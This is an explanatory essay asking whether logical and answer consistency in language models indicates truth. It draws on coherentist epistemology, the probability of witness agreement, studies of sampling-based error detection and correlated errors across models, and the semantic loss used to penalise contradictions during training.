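# Does internal factual consistency in neural models track truth, and how can it be tested?

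## What consistency and truth mean for a neural model

A language model is a neural network that produces text, and much of that text makes claims about the world. Researchers can check these claims against the facts, which requires knowing the facts, or check them against one another for contradictions, which requires only the claims and some logic. Looking for contradictions takes much less work, and much research now relies on it. However, a model whose answers never contradict one another may still be wrong. For example, a model could say, falsely but without contradicting itself, that Paris is in Italy, that Parisians vote in Italian elections, that Italian is the city's official language and that a train from Paris to Rome crosses no border.

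Consistency is the absence of logical contradiction within a set of statements or answers. It is a weak property, since "Paris is in France" and "seven is larger than two" are consistent only because neither bears on the other. Coherence is stronger because it also requires the statements to support one another. Correspondence is agreement between a statement and the state of the world. The answers about an Italian Paris are consistent and fairly coherent, but they lack correspondence altogether.

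Support is harder to define than contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes several attempts. A. C. Ewing required that every belief in a coherent set follow logically from the rest, which almost no real set of beliefs satisfies. The entry gives three propositions about a robbery as an example: John was at the scene, John owns a gun of the type the robber used, and John deposited a large sum the next day. These clearly cohere, but none follows from the other two. C. I. Lewis therefore required only that the rest of the set make each member more probable. Laurence BonJour used a list of criteria, including the number and strength of the inferential links and the absence of unexplained anomalies, but gave no rule for weighing them against each other. Machine-learning papers use the term even more loosely, and in some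 of their methods "coherence" means how well a model can predict each statement from the others.

### Three statements and one rule

The statements "Paris is in France", "France is in Europe" and "Paris is in Europe" can each be true or false, which gives eight possible assignments. One rule connects them: if Paris is in France and France is in Europe, then Paris is in Europe.

| Paris is in France | France is in Europe | Paris is in Europe | Obeys the rule? | Marks that match the world |
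|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | yes | 3 |
| true | true | false | no | 2 |
| true | false | true | yes | 2 |
| true | false | false | yes | 1 |
| false | true | true | yes | 2 |
| false | true | false | yes | 1 |
| false | false | true | yes | 1 |
| false | false | false | yes | 0 |

The rule excludes one assignment. Of the seven consistent assignments that remain, one is correct and another gets everything wrong.

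*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) tests language models on rules of this shape (its example runs from golden retriever to dog to mammal) and gives each kind of rule an informativeness score. The chain of three statements scores 0.193, a plain implication between two statements 0.415, and the rule that a statement and its negation must differ in truth value 1.0. These scores match the number of bits by which each rule narrows the set of possible truth assignments. The Paris rule leaves seven of eight assignments, so it provides log₂(8/7), or 0.193, bits, while singling out one of the eight takes three. Adding negations does not supply the missing bits. With "Paris is not in France" and the negations of the other two statements, there are six statements and 64 assignments. The negation rules cut these to eight, and the Paris rule again cuts the eight to seven.

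Here, requiring consistency slightly lowers the average score. Picking at random from all eight assignments gets 12 of 24 marks right on average, or 50%. Picking only from the seven consistent ones gets 10 of 21, or about 48%, because the excluded assignment had two of its three marks right.

Truth labels narrow the set of consistent assignments. A truth label is a true or false mark from a source independent of the model, such as an atlas. If "Paris is in France" is labelled true, three consistent assignments remain. If "France is in Europe" is also labelled true, only the correct assignment remains, and we can infer "Paris is in Europe" from the rule without checking the atlas again. Logic can therefore carry truth from labelled statements to unlabelled ones, but some statements must first be labelled from an outside source.

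### Theories of truth and the isolation objection

Philosophers disagree about whether truth is a relation to the world. The correspondence theory holds that it is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* quotes Bertrand Russell's version, in which "a belief is true when there is a corresponding fact". On the coherence theory, a proposition is true if and only if it coheres with some specified set of propositions. Coherence has to be stronger than consistency, as the encyclopedia's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* explains, because two propositions that contradict each other can each be consistent with the set, and both would then be true. Russell asked which set counts, since the proposition that Jane Austen was hanged for murder coheres with one set and the proposition that she died in her bed coheres with another. Defenders answer that the set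 must be one that people actually believe, and nobody believes the set that includes the hanging. Researchers who mark a model's answers against an answer key take the correspondence theory for granted.

Most modern coherentists also don't dispute the correspondence theory of truth. Their theory is about justification. They hold that a belief is justified by fitting with other beliefs, and this fit is supposed to be evidence of truth. The isolation objection is that coherence is internal to a system of beliefs, so a system can be perfectly coherent while cut off from the world. A related objection is that any coherent system could have an equally coherent rival that is incompatible with it. The usual reply gives a special role to beliefs that are close to experience, and holds that coherence can strengthen the warrant they already have (when it can do so is a question for probability theory).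 The atlas had the same role as these beliefs in the Paris example.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly, in *AIs Want to Be Honest*, thinks a language model is not cut off in this way. He hypothesizes that models are biased towards truth. He argues that true facts support one another across all fields of knowledge, and that a model trained on enormous amounts of text learns these connections and relies on them to answer questions. A falsehood then conflicts with the rest of what the model has learned.

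This has some merit, because people in contact with the world wrote most of the training text, so the text is not an arbitrary coherent system. But Kelly also writes that consensus among sources sets the direction of the bias, and sources can agree on an error. A reader's comment below the essay gives geocentrism as an example. The essay contains no measurements. It relies on what Claude, Anthropic's model, outputs when Kelly asks it about correct answers, which is weak evidence about how the model works.

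### The parts of a model that matter here

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe how a language model processes text in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. The model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers, where information moves from earlier tokens to later ones. It then outputs a next-token probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. The numbers inside the layers are called the model's activations.

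Training adjusts a model to lower its loss, a number that measures how bad its outputs are. In the first and longest phase of training, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the text. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.30. Because the loss compares the model's predictions with the text, predicting a popular error lowers the loss wherever the text repeats that error.

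Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a system trained to predict words could still represent truth, contrary to some critics, because a system's goal does not determine how the system reaches it. Natural selection favoured reproduction, and humans track truth in some domains as a by-product. Tracking truth may likewise help a model predict text. Whether any given model does so is an empirical question.

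A credence is the probability that a model, or a probe on it, assigns to a statement being true. This differs from a next-token probability. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 after "The capital of France is", it isn't necessarily 60% confident that Paris is the capital, because the other 0.4 may go to "the", "located" or "a", which can begin other true completions. *Are language models rational?* (2024) goes further and denies that a model's probabilities measure strength of belief in any proposition. Researchers therefore need a proxy for credence. They can ask the model whether a statement is true and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no", or they can train a probe.

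A probe is a small classifier whose only input is a model's activations. Herrmann and Levinstein compare probing to inferring from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim. Many probing methods use contrast pairs, which consist of either a question completed once with "yes" and once with "no" or a statement and its negation. Consistent credences for the two halves of a pair must add up to one.

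### Four claims that need different evidence

These terms let us distinguish four claims that are easy to confuse: that a model's outputs are consistent, that its internal states are consistent, that consistency predicts accuracy, and that enforcing consistency raises accuracy. Evidence for one of these claims often does not support another.

Researchers test a model's consistency by asking it related questions and comparing the answers. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define consistency as a relation among several outputs and note that one can often check it without an external source of truth. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on 350 families of reworded logic questions. Without worked examples in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 86% consistency on propositional logic but only 50% on nested negation.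 The paper adds that high accuracy does not guarantee consistency. *Automated Consistency Analysis of LLMs* (2025) states that accuracy implies consistency, but this is true only of perfect accuracy, since true statements cannot contradict one another. A model that is right 90% of the time could still contradict itself on up to 20% of paired yes/no questions, if every error falls in a different pair.

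Testing internal consistency requires a probe and a set of logically related statements. Herrmann and Levinstein treat accuracy and coherence as separate requirements for anything in a model to count as a belief. Coherence in their sense covers rewordings and compound statements, so a probe that works on "Paris is in France" and on "Proust was a French author" must also work on the two joined by "and". Coherence can be tested without truth labels. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the credences for "even" and "odd" should still sum to one. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) measures how far a set of credences is from being a probability distribution.

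It is easy to read too much into a good score on such a test. The probe is a classifier trained separately from the model, so if its training rewarded consistency, the consistency may come more from the probe than from the model. Herrmann and Levinstein add that a probe can pass by tracking a property other than truth, such as whether most Westerners believe a sentence. Good internal scores also do not guarantee true outputs, since a prompt full of false statements can lead a model to answer falsely even when its activations still distinguish true from false.

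Testing whether consistency predicts accuracy requires truth labels, because the two have to be correlated. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family to graduate-level multiple-choice questions (the GPQA Diamond benchmark) and competition mathematics. Each model answered each question 50 times, and Ding recorded how many of the 50 answers agreed and whether the majority answer was right. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness was positive in every condition but never strong, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59. GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of the GPQA entries, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, so the figures may not carry over to newer systems. Giving the same answer repeatedly to one question is also a narrower property than logical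 consistency across many questions.

Difficulty complicates any such correlation, because easy questions tend to produce answers that are both stable and right. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran AI agents repeatedly on the same tasks. Accuracy was 82–87% on tasks where an agent behaved consistently and 41–65% on tasks where it did not. On the hardest tasks, this advantage disappeared. Of 61 cases of consistent behaviour, 52 were scored as wrong, though the paper counts only about 70% of those as real commitments to a wrong answer.

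When whole models are compared, the relationship between consistency and accuracy varies with the group of models. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found a correlation between accuracy and consistency across paraphrases of −0.51 among smaller models and +0.79 among larger ones. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) found no clear relation among small open models answering clinical questions. Llama 3.2 was only moderately consistent in that study but was the most accurate model on most of the datasets. A finding that more consistent models are more accurate therefore applies to a particular group of models, and is a poor guide to which of a single model's answers to trust.

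Testing whether enforcing consistency raises accuracy requires an experiment, because even a strong correlation between the two would not show causation. The experiment needs one model trained for consistency and a comparison model trained in the same way without it, both scored against truth labels. *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025) reports human-labeled accuracy of 0.499 for the original Llama 2 7B Chat and 0.523 after ordinary fine-tuning. The version trained for consistency was about as accurate as the ordinary fine-tuned one, but it more often answered both wordings of a question correctly. Without the ordinary fine-tuned model for comparison, its accuracy gain over the original would have looked like an effect of consistency training.

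The Paris example shows why removing a contradiction can make a model either more or less accurate. A model that marks the three statements true, true and false can become consistent by changing any one mark. One of these changes makes all three answers right, while each of the other two reduces the number of right answers from two to one. Pres and colleagues, who favour training for consistency, warn that a model could also avoid contradicting itself by becoming so cautious that it says very little. They recommend pairing the consistency objective with one that rewards helpful and specific answers. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) reports finding methods that repair contradictions, but no effective way to ensure that the answers also match reality.

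## When consistent answers are more likely to be true

Agreement is evidence of truth when error is unlikely to have produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes C. I. Lewis's classic 1946 statement of this idea, about "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". Each witness may deserve little trust, and the story may be improbable, but false witnesses have so many stories to choose from that two would rarely pick the same one. Lewis compared this coincidence to drawing the one white marble from a very large lot several times in a row.

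### Two witnesses and ten possible answers

Suppose a question has ten possible answers, all equally likely beforehand, and two witnesses answer it independently. Each is right 60% of the time, and a witness who is wrong is equally likely to give any of the nine wrong answers. Both are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Both are wrong with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, but only a ninth of the time do they then give the same wrong answer, so the probability that they agree on a wrong answer is about 0.018. They therefore agree about 38% of the time, and when they agree they are right with probability 0.36/0.378, or about 95%.

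| The two witnesses | How often they agree | Chance that an agreed answer is true |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, each right 60% of the time | 38% | 95% |
| One copies the other on half the questions | 69% | 70% |
| One always copies the other | 100% | 60% |
| Independent, each right 60%, all errors on one popular wrong answer | 52% | 69% |
| Independent, each right 20% | 11% | 36% |
| Independent, each right 10% | 10% | 10% |
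| Independent, each right 5% | 10% | 2% |

A witness who always copies adds no evidence, and copying half the time removes most of the benefit. Witnesses who are right 10% of the time are only guessing, so their agreement leaves the probability that their answer is true at 10%. Witnesses who do a little better than guessing can provide strong evidence if there are enough of them. If five independent witnesses are each right 20% of the time and all give the same answer, the probability that it is true is 86%.

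The popular wrong answer matters because it makes wrong witnesses more likely to agree. Let p be the accuracy of each witness and c the probability that two wrong answers are the same. If two witnesses err independently, an answer they agree on is true with probability p²/(p² + (1 − p)²c). This is higher than p only when p is greater than c(1 − p). Accuracy must therefore exceed 10% if errors are spread evenly over nine wrong answers (c = 1/9), and 50% if every error falls on the same wrong answer (c = 1).

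### Whether agreement can rescue worthless reports

Lewis thought each report needed some credibility of its own before agreement could strengthen it. Laurence BonJour took up the witness example in 1985 and disagreed, writing that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required" as long as the witnesses are independent. He wanted coherence to justify beliefs without relying on any that already had some support.

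Michael Huemer in 1997 and Erik Olsson in 2002 proved that BonJour was wrong, at least on the usual definitions. A witness's report of a story A is worthless if hearing it leaves the probability of A unchanged, which means that the witness is as likely to tell the story when it is false as when it is true. Two witnesses are independent if, once we know whether A is true, hearing one report doesn't change the probability of the other. We can then multiply the probabilities of the two reports, so a pair of worthless reports is also as likely when A is false as when it is true. By Bayes' theorem, hearing both leaves the probability of A unchanged. If each report raises the probability of A on its own, two independent reports together raise it further.

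These definitions are open to dispute. William Roche reads BonJour as requiring only that each report give its story a probability of one half. With ten possible answers, a witness who is right half the time is far better than chance, and two such witnesses who agree are right 90% of the time. On this reading, BonJour's claim is correct, but each report is already useful evidence on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this reading non-standard and notes that BonJour gradually moved away from his original position.

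### Measuring the coherence of different statements

Agreement on a single answer is the simplest case of coherence. Statements can also support one another without saying the same thing, like the answers about an Italian Paris, and then we need a measure of how well they fit together. Two of the best-known measures use only the probabilities that the statements had before anyone reported them. The overlap measure of David Glass and Olsson divides the probability that both statements are true by the probability that at least one is. Tomoji Shogenji's measure divides the probability that both are true by the product of their separate probabilities, which gives how many times more likely they are to be true together than if they were independent.

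The two measures can disagree. Suppose a crime has ten equally likely suspects. If two witnesses both name John, the overlap is 1 and Shogenji's measure gives 0.1/(0.1 × 0.1) = 10. If both say only that the culprit was John, Paul or Mary, the overlap is still 1 but Shogenji's measure falls to 3.3. Olsson suggested that the overlap captures how far the statements agree, while Shogenji's measure captures how striking the agreement is.

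A measure of coherence is truth-conducive if a more coherent set of statements is always more likely to be true, other things being equal. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that coherence is not truth-conducive, because adding a statement that explains the rest can make a set more coherent. "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety cannot fly" fit together badly until someone adds "Tweety is a penguin". The larger set makes an extra claim, so it seems less likely to be true as a whole. Luc Bovens and Olsson replied that this comparison leaves out the evidence. Someone reported that Tweety is a penguin, and the larger set can be more probable given all the reports.

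### The impossibility results

Later proofs that account for the reports still show that no coherence measure can be truth-conducive. In *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* (2006), Bovens and Hartmann assume that each statement comes from its own source, that the sources are independent and equally reliable, and that each report depends only on whether its own statement is true. They also assume that coherence is a function of the statements' prior probabilities and that it ranks all sets of statements in a single order.

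Let x be the probability that a source reports a statement if it is false, divided by the probability that it reports it if true. Reliability is then 1 − x, which is 1 for a perfect source and 0 for a worthless one. For three statements, let w₀ be the prior probability that all are true, w₁ that exactly one is false, and so on. After all three reports, the probability that every statement is true is

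w₀ / (w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + w₃x³).

Bovens and Hartmann compare two sets of three statements, here called X and Y.

| Set | All true | One false | Two false | All false | All true, given reports at reliability 0.9 | All true, given reports at reliability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Y | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

At reliability 0.9, sources rarely report falsehoods, so the main risk is that exactly one statement is false, which is more likely in X. With less reliable sources, there is a real chance that two statements are false, which is much more likely in Y. So Y is more likely than X to be true when the sources are good, but less likely when they are weaker. A coherence measure uses only the prior probabilities, which do not depend on reliability, so its ranking of the two sets stays the same. Whichever set it ranks higher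 is less likely to be true at some level of reliability.

Olsson's 2005 theorem applies even to just two witnesses who both report A. We are unsure whether the witnesses are reliable, and their reports can change our minds about it. Olsson shows that, for any coherence measure whose value for this pair of reports depends on the probabilities we assign, we can choose the initial probability of reliability so that A is less likely to be true in the more coherent case. His proof lets the prior probability of A vary, whereas Bovens and Hartmann keep the prior probability of the whole set of claims fixed.

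Even in these favourable conditions, we cannot always tell from coherence alone which of two sets of a language model's answers is more likely to be true. We may also need to know how reliable the model is on such questions, and finding that out usually takes truth labels.

### Replies to the proofs

Bovens and Hartmann think the weakest assumption is that all sets of statements can be ranked in a single order of coherence. If some pairs of sets can't be ranked, X and Y may be one of those pairs. Their result also doesn't hold for sets of two statements once we fix both the reliability of the sources and the prior probability that both statements are true.

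Huemer later decided that his 1997 argument was mistaken. *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, which summarises an article he published in 2011, rejects the usual definition of independence as too strict. The definition is meant to rule out witnesses who copy each other, and he thinks a weaker condition is enough for this. After one witness asserts A, the other must be more likely to agree if A is true than if it is false. He also redefines a worthless report as one that leaves the probability of A unchanged when the other witness does not assert A. Under these definitions, agreement between worthless reports can raise the probability of A.

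I think this concedes Lewis's point. Suppose A has a prior probability of 50%, and each of two independent witnesses asserts it 60% of the time if it is true and 40% of the time if it is false. If only one witness asserts A, its probability stays at 50%, so the reports are worthless in Huemer's new sense. If both assert it, the probability rises to 69%. But if one asserts it and we have not yet heard from the other, the probability rises to 60%, so each report is some evidence on its own. The same is true of any example that meets Huemer's conditions, because the probability after one report is an average of two cases. If the other witness also asserts A, the probability is higher than the prior, and if not, it equals the prior.

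One of Huemer's two further objections to the impossibility results is that coherence depends on more than the content of the reports. Two witnesses who each assert A once support it more than one witness who asserts it twice, although the contents are the same. This matters for language models because it is easy to mistake repeated answers from one model for reports from several witnesses.

His other objection is that a fair comparison should also hold fixed the prior probability of each individual statement. The sets X and Y fail this condition, since their statements have average priors of 0.28 and 0.42. Huemer says that the theorem can no longer be proved once this condition is added. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, he is right about sets of three statements but not about sets of four. For example, two sets of four can both give every statement a prior of 0.37 and have a 0.10 probability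 that all four are true. In the first set, the other possibilities are that exactly two statements are false (0.54) or all four are (0.36). In the second, they are that exactly one is false (0.09) or exactly three are (0.81). When the formula is extended to four statements, the ranking again reverses as reliability changes. The first set is more probable than the second at reliability 0.9 (0.95 against 0.91), but less probable at reliability 0.5 (0.39 against 0.41).

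Shogenji (2007), in *Why does coherence appear truth-conducive?*, accepts the negative results and explains why coherence still looks like evidence. His example is Sarah, who suspects that she is pregnant because of persistent nausea, a memory of recent sex and a preliminary test result. If these pieces of evidence are independent given whether she is pregnant, the probability of pregnancy depends only on its prior and on how strongly each piece supports it. Their coherence makes no further difference. But the pieces of coherent evidence tend to be individually strong. If Sarah instead remembered not having had sex recently, her evidence would be less coherent, and that memory would also count against pregnancy by itself.

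In the example with ten possible answers, the two witnesses agree 37.8% of the time, while guessers would agree 10% of the time. When both witnesses give a particular answer, Shogenji's measure of their reports is the ratio of these rates, 3.78. For independent evidence, the measure minus 1 equals the product of the two individual increases in the hypothesis's probability, divided by its prior times one minus its prior. Each witness raises the probability of the answer from 0.1 to 0.6, so this is 0.5 × 0.5/(0.1 × 0.9) = 2.78. We could therefore estimate the accuracy of independent witnesses from how often they agree, without an answer key, but we would still need to know whether they are better or worse than guessing, because the product is also positive when both are worse.

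The impossibility results are about whether coherence always goes with truth. Staffan Angere's computer simulations, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggest that it usually does. For almost all the established measures of coherence, higher coherence went with higher probability in most cases. Researchers still have to measure how well this rule of thumb works for language models.

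### Asking one model many times

A language model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has computed, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Answer voting means sampling many answers and keeping the most common one. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They sampled 40 worked solutions to each problem and voted on the final answers. With PaLM 540B, a Google model that is now outdated, this raised accuracy on a set of grade-school math problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

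Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. One sample is usually wrong, but a vote over many samples is almost always right. Now suppose the model gives the same wrong answer the other 60% of the time. One sample is still usually wrong, but now the vote is almost always wrong too. Voting helps when the correct answer is the one the model gives most often, and taking more samples doesn't help when it isn't. This is why Ding could find so many graduate-level questions on which GPT-4.1 answered consistently but its majority answer was wrong.

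Voting needs short answers that can be counted. SelfCheckGPT, a method from Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), applies the same idea to longer text. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style biographies, sampled 20 more versions of each, and scored every sentence by how poorly the other versions supported it. If the model makes up a date of birth, the other versions will probably contain different dates. About 73% of the 1,908 sentences contained an error, so ranking them randomly would give an average precision of about 73% at finding errors. The best variant of SelfCheckGPT reached 93%. These results are also dated, since few current models would make errors in nearly three quarters of their sentences.

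Semantic entropy measures the spread of meanings in a set of sampled answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), writing in *Nature*, put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. They compute the entropy of the groups, −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the probability. If all ten samples mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If they split into groups of five, three and two, it is about 1.03 using natural logarithms.

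Researchers usually score such detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Random guessing scores 0.5. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, and 0.691 for entropy that treats different wordings as different answers. But semantic entropy was designed to find errors that vary from one sample to the next, and it is 0 for a misconception that a model repeats every time.

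### Rewordings and related forecasts

Rewording a question can also expose unstable answers that depend on surface details. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) built ParaRel, a set of 328 sentence patterns that express 38 relations, such as where a person was born. They filled in the subject and had models predict the missing object. BERT-large, an early Google language model, gave the same prediction for two wordings of the same fact only about 61% of the time. If the fact has a single correct answer, at least one prediction in each mismatched pair was wrong. We learn less when the predictions match, because both come from the same model and could repeat the same error.

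Forecasting offers a stricter test, because each forecast is a probability and the rules of probability connect different forecasts. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures violations of these rules by how much money a trader could make from them. Suppose a model gives each of two opposing parties a 60% chance of winning the same election. A trader could sell the model a bet on each party for 60 cents, with each bet paying a dollar if that party wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most a dollar, since at most one party can win, and so keeps at least 20 cents.

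They compared these violations with Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Forecasters with fewer violations tended to have better Brier scores. This is useful because researchers can measure violations on the day of the forecast, before they know the outcomes needed to calculate Brier scores.

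The correlation holds among the forecasters tested, but it need not hold for others. A model that gives every event and its negation 50% has no violations on this check and a Brier score of 0.25. A model that gives 90% to events that don't happen and 10% to their negations also has no violations, but its Brier score is 0.81. If developers selected or trained models on the consistency score, they could end up with forecasters like these, and consistency would no longer be a good sign of accuracy.

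### Errors that one model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues studied the errors that sampling misses in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025). They took a model's most likely answer to each question and sampled 15 more. If the answer was wrong and all 16 meant the same thing, they called it a self-consistent error. The questions came from TriviaQA (general trivia) and SciQ (science). To compare detectors fairly, they built two test sets with equal numbers of errors, one with only self-consistent errors and the other with only inconsistent ones.

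| Detector | AUROC on inconsistent errors | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The ranges cover four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on both datasets. The semantic entropy result follows largely from the setup, because Tan and colleagues selected errors that had no variation in meaning between samples. Correct answers vary a little, so the detector can rate them as more likely to be wrong than the errors, which is how it scores below 0.5. The other rows are more informative because those detectors do not use variation between samples, yet they also do worse on self-consistent errors. Probes hold up best, but they are trained on truth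 labels.

Larger models may not solve this. Across five Qwen2.5 models and four Llama models, inconsistent errors became much rarer with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. If this continues in newer models, the model will repeat a growing share of its remaining errors every time. Checking whether samples agree could then become a worse way to find errors, even as overall accuracy improves.

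A second model can help detect self-consistent errors, because it may not have learned the same misconceptions. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore passed each answer through another model, trained a probe on that model's activations, and combined its score with the original probe's. AUROC on self-consistent errors rose to 0.81–0.93 for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. Some of this gain probably comes from using a better model rather than a different one. When they checked Qwen2.5-7B's science answers with Qwen2.5-72B, the best combination gave no weight to the smaller model's probe.

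### Errors that different models share

Evidence from a much larger group of models is less encouraging. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models answering 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm had 71 models answering 14,042. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer to questions that both got wrong.

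On Helm, which has three wrong options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7%. Even unrelated models might agree more often than chance, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But for someone who wants to use agreement as evidence, a shared wrong answer is equally misleading whether it comes from shared training data or from a cleverly written question.

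These figures are estimates of c in the witness formula. If two models err independently and are each right 60% of the time on ten-option questions, an answer they agree on is true 95% of the time when errors are evenly spread, but 84% of the time when c is 0.42. At that value of c, an agreed answer is more likely to be true than a single model's answer only if the models are right more than about 30% of the time. On Helm's four-option questions, this threshold rises from 25% with evenly spread errors to 37.5%.

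Even 84% is probably too high, because models tend to find the same questions hard. Suppose the 60% is an average over equal numbers of easy questions, which each model gets right 90% of the time, and hard ones, which each gets right 30% of the time. If c is 0.42 for both kinds, an agreed answer is true more than 99% of the time on the easy questions. On the hard ones, where we most need help, it is true about 30% of the time, so agreement adds almost nothing to one model's answer.

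The 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues found is compatible with these results. They asked open-ended questions, which have many more possible wrong answers, and counted only cases where the second model also made the same error every time. Kim and colleagues offered just a few wrong options and counted only questions that both models got wrong. Agreement between two models on a free-form answer is therefore probably better evidence that the answer is true than agreement on a multiple-choice option.

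Choosing models from different companies makes shared errors less likely, but only to a degree. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after accounting for company and architecture. On Helm, when one model in a pair was one standard deviation more accurate, the pair's errors matched about 5 percentage points more often. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

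Shared errors also distort evaluations that use one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues used one model, the judge, as the answer key, so other models' wrong answers counted as correct whenever the judge had given the same answer. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company. Models more accurate than the judge scored too low because some of their correct answers were marked wrong. Kim and colleagues recommend using ground-truth data to calibrate the error estimates for each judge-model pair.

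## Penalising contradictions during training

Consistency can be a training target as well as a sign of accuracy. Developers write rules that connect facts, calculate how badly a model's credences break them, and add the result to the training loss. This consistency penalty works on unlabelled statements, but it is the same for any two sets of answers that both obey the rules.

### The whale and its gills

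The rule "if a whale is a fish, it has gills" is correct, even though whales are not fish and have no gills. Suppose a model's credence is 0.9 in "a whale is a fish" and 0.3 in "a whale has gills". The rule fails only if the first statement is true and the second is false. If we treat the two statements as independent, the probability of this is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the rule holds with probability 0.37. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, −ln 0.37, or about 0.99. We multiply the penalty by a weight that sets how much consistency counts, add it to the ordinary loss and train the model as usual.

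Training follows the gradient of the loss, which measures the effect of a small change in each credence. If a is the credence in the premise and b is the credence in the conclusion, the penalty is −ln(1 − a(1 − b)). A small increase in b reduces the penalty by 2.43 times the increase, while an equal decrease in a reduces it by 1.89 times the decrease. Training therefore raises the credence in "has gills" more strongly than it lowers the credence in "is a fish".

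The imbalance is larger in practice, because a network adjusts the log-odds of an answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), rather than the probability itself. On that scale, the pull on "has gills" is three times as strong as the pull on "is a fish" (0.51 against 0.17). If we follow the gradient in small steps until "has gills" reaches 0.95, "is a fish" falls only to 0.79. The rule then holds with probability 0.96 and the penalty is close to zero, but the model now gives high probability to two false statements instead of one. A real network uses the same weights for both answers, so it would not follow exactly this path.

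This penalty mostly raises the probability of the conclusion if a + b is above 1 and mostly lowers the probability of the premise if a + b is below 1, regardless of what is true about whales.

Labelling the premise "a whale is a fish" as false does not stop the penalty from raising the credence in "has gills" while the premise remains credible. If the label and the rule have equal weight, the credence in "has gills" rises from 0.3 to about 0.6 by the time the credence in the premise has fallen to 0.1. To prevent this, we need either to label the conclusion too or to use a rule that switches off when the premise is known to be false.

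### Semantic loss and soft logic

The penalty in the whale example is a case of semantic loss, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, defined for any rule in propositional logic. For a rule α and a list of credences p, it is, up to a constant factor,

L(α, p) = −log Σ ( ∏ pᵢ × ∏ (1 − pⱼ) ).

The sum runs over every assignment of true and false that satisfies the rule. Within each assignment, i runs over the statements marked true and j over those marked false. Three assignments satisfy the whale rule: both statements true (0.27), only "has gills" true (0.03) and both false (0.07). These add up to 0.37. The number of possible assignments doubles with each new statement, so Xu and colleagues compile larger rules into a circuit that computes the sum without listing every assignment.

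They prove that this is the only function that satisfies a set of natural requirements. Two of these are that logically equivalent rules get the same loss, and that a rule consisting of a single statement gets the ordinary loss for a truth label, so one formula covers both labels and rules. The requirements also imply that the loss is zero whenever a model is certain of an assignment that obeys the rule. All seven consistent assignments in the Paris example therefore get a loss of zero, including the one with every mark wrong.

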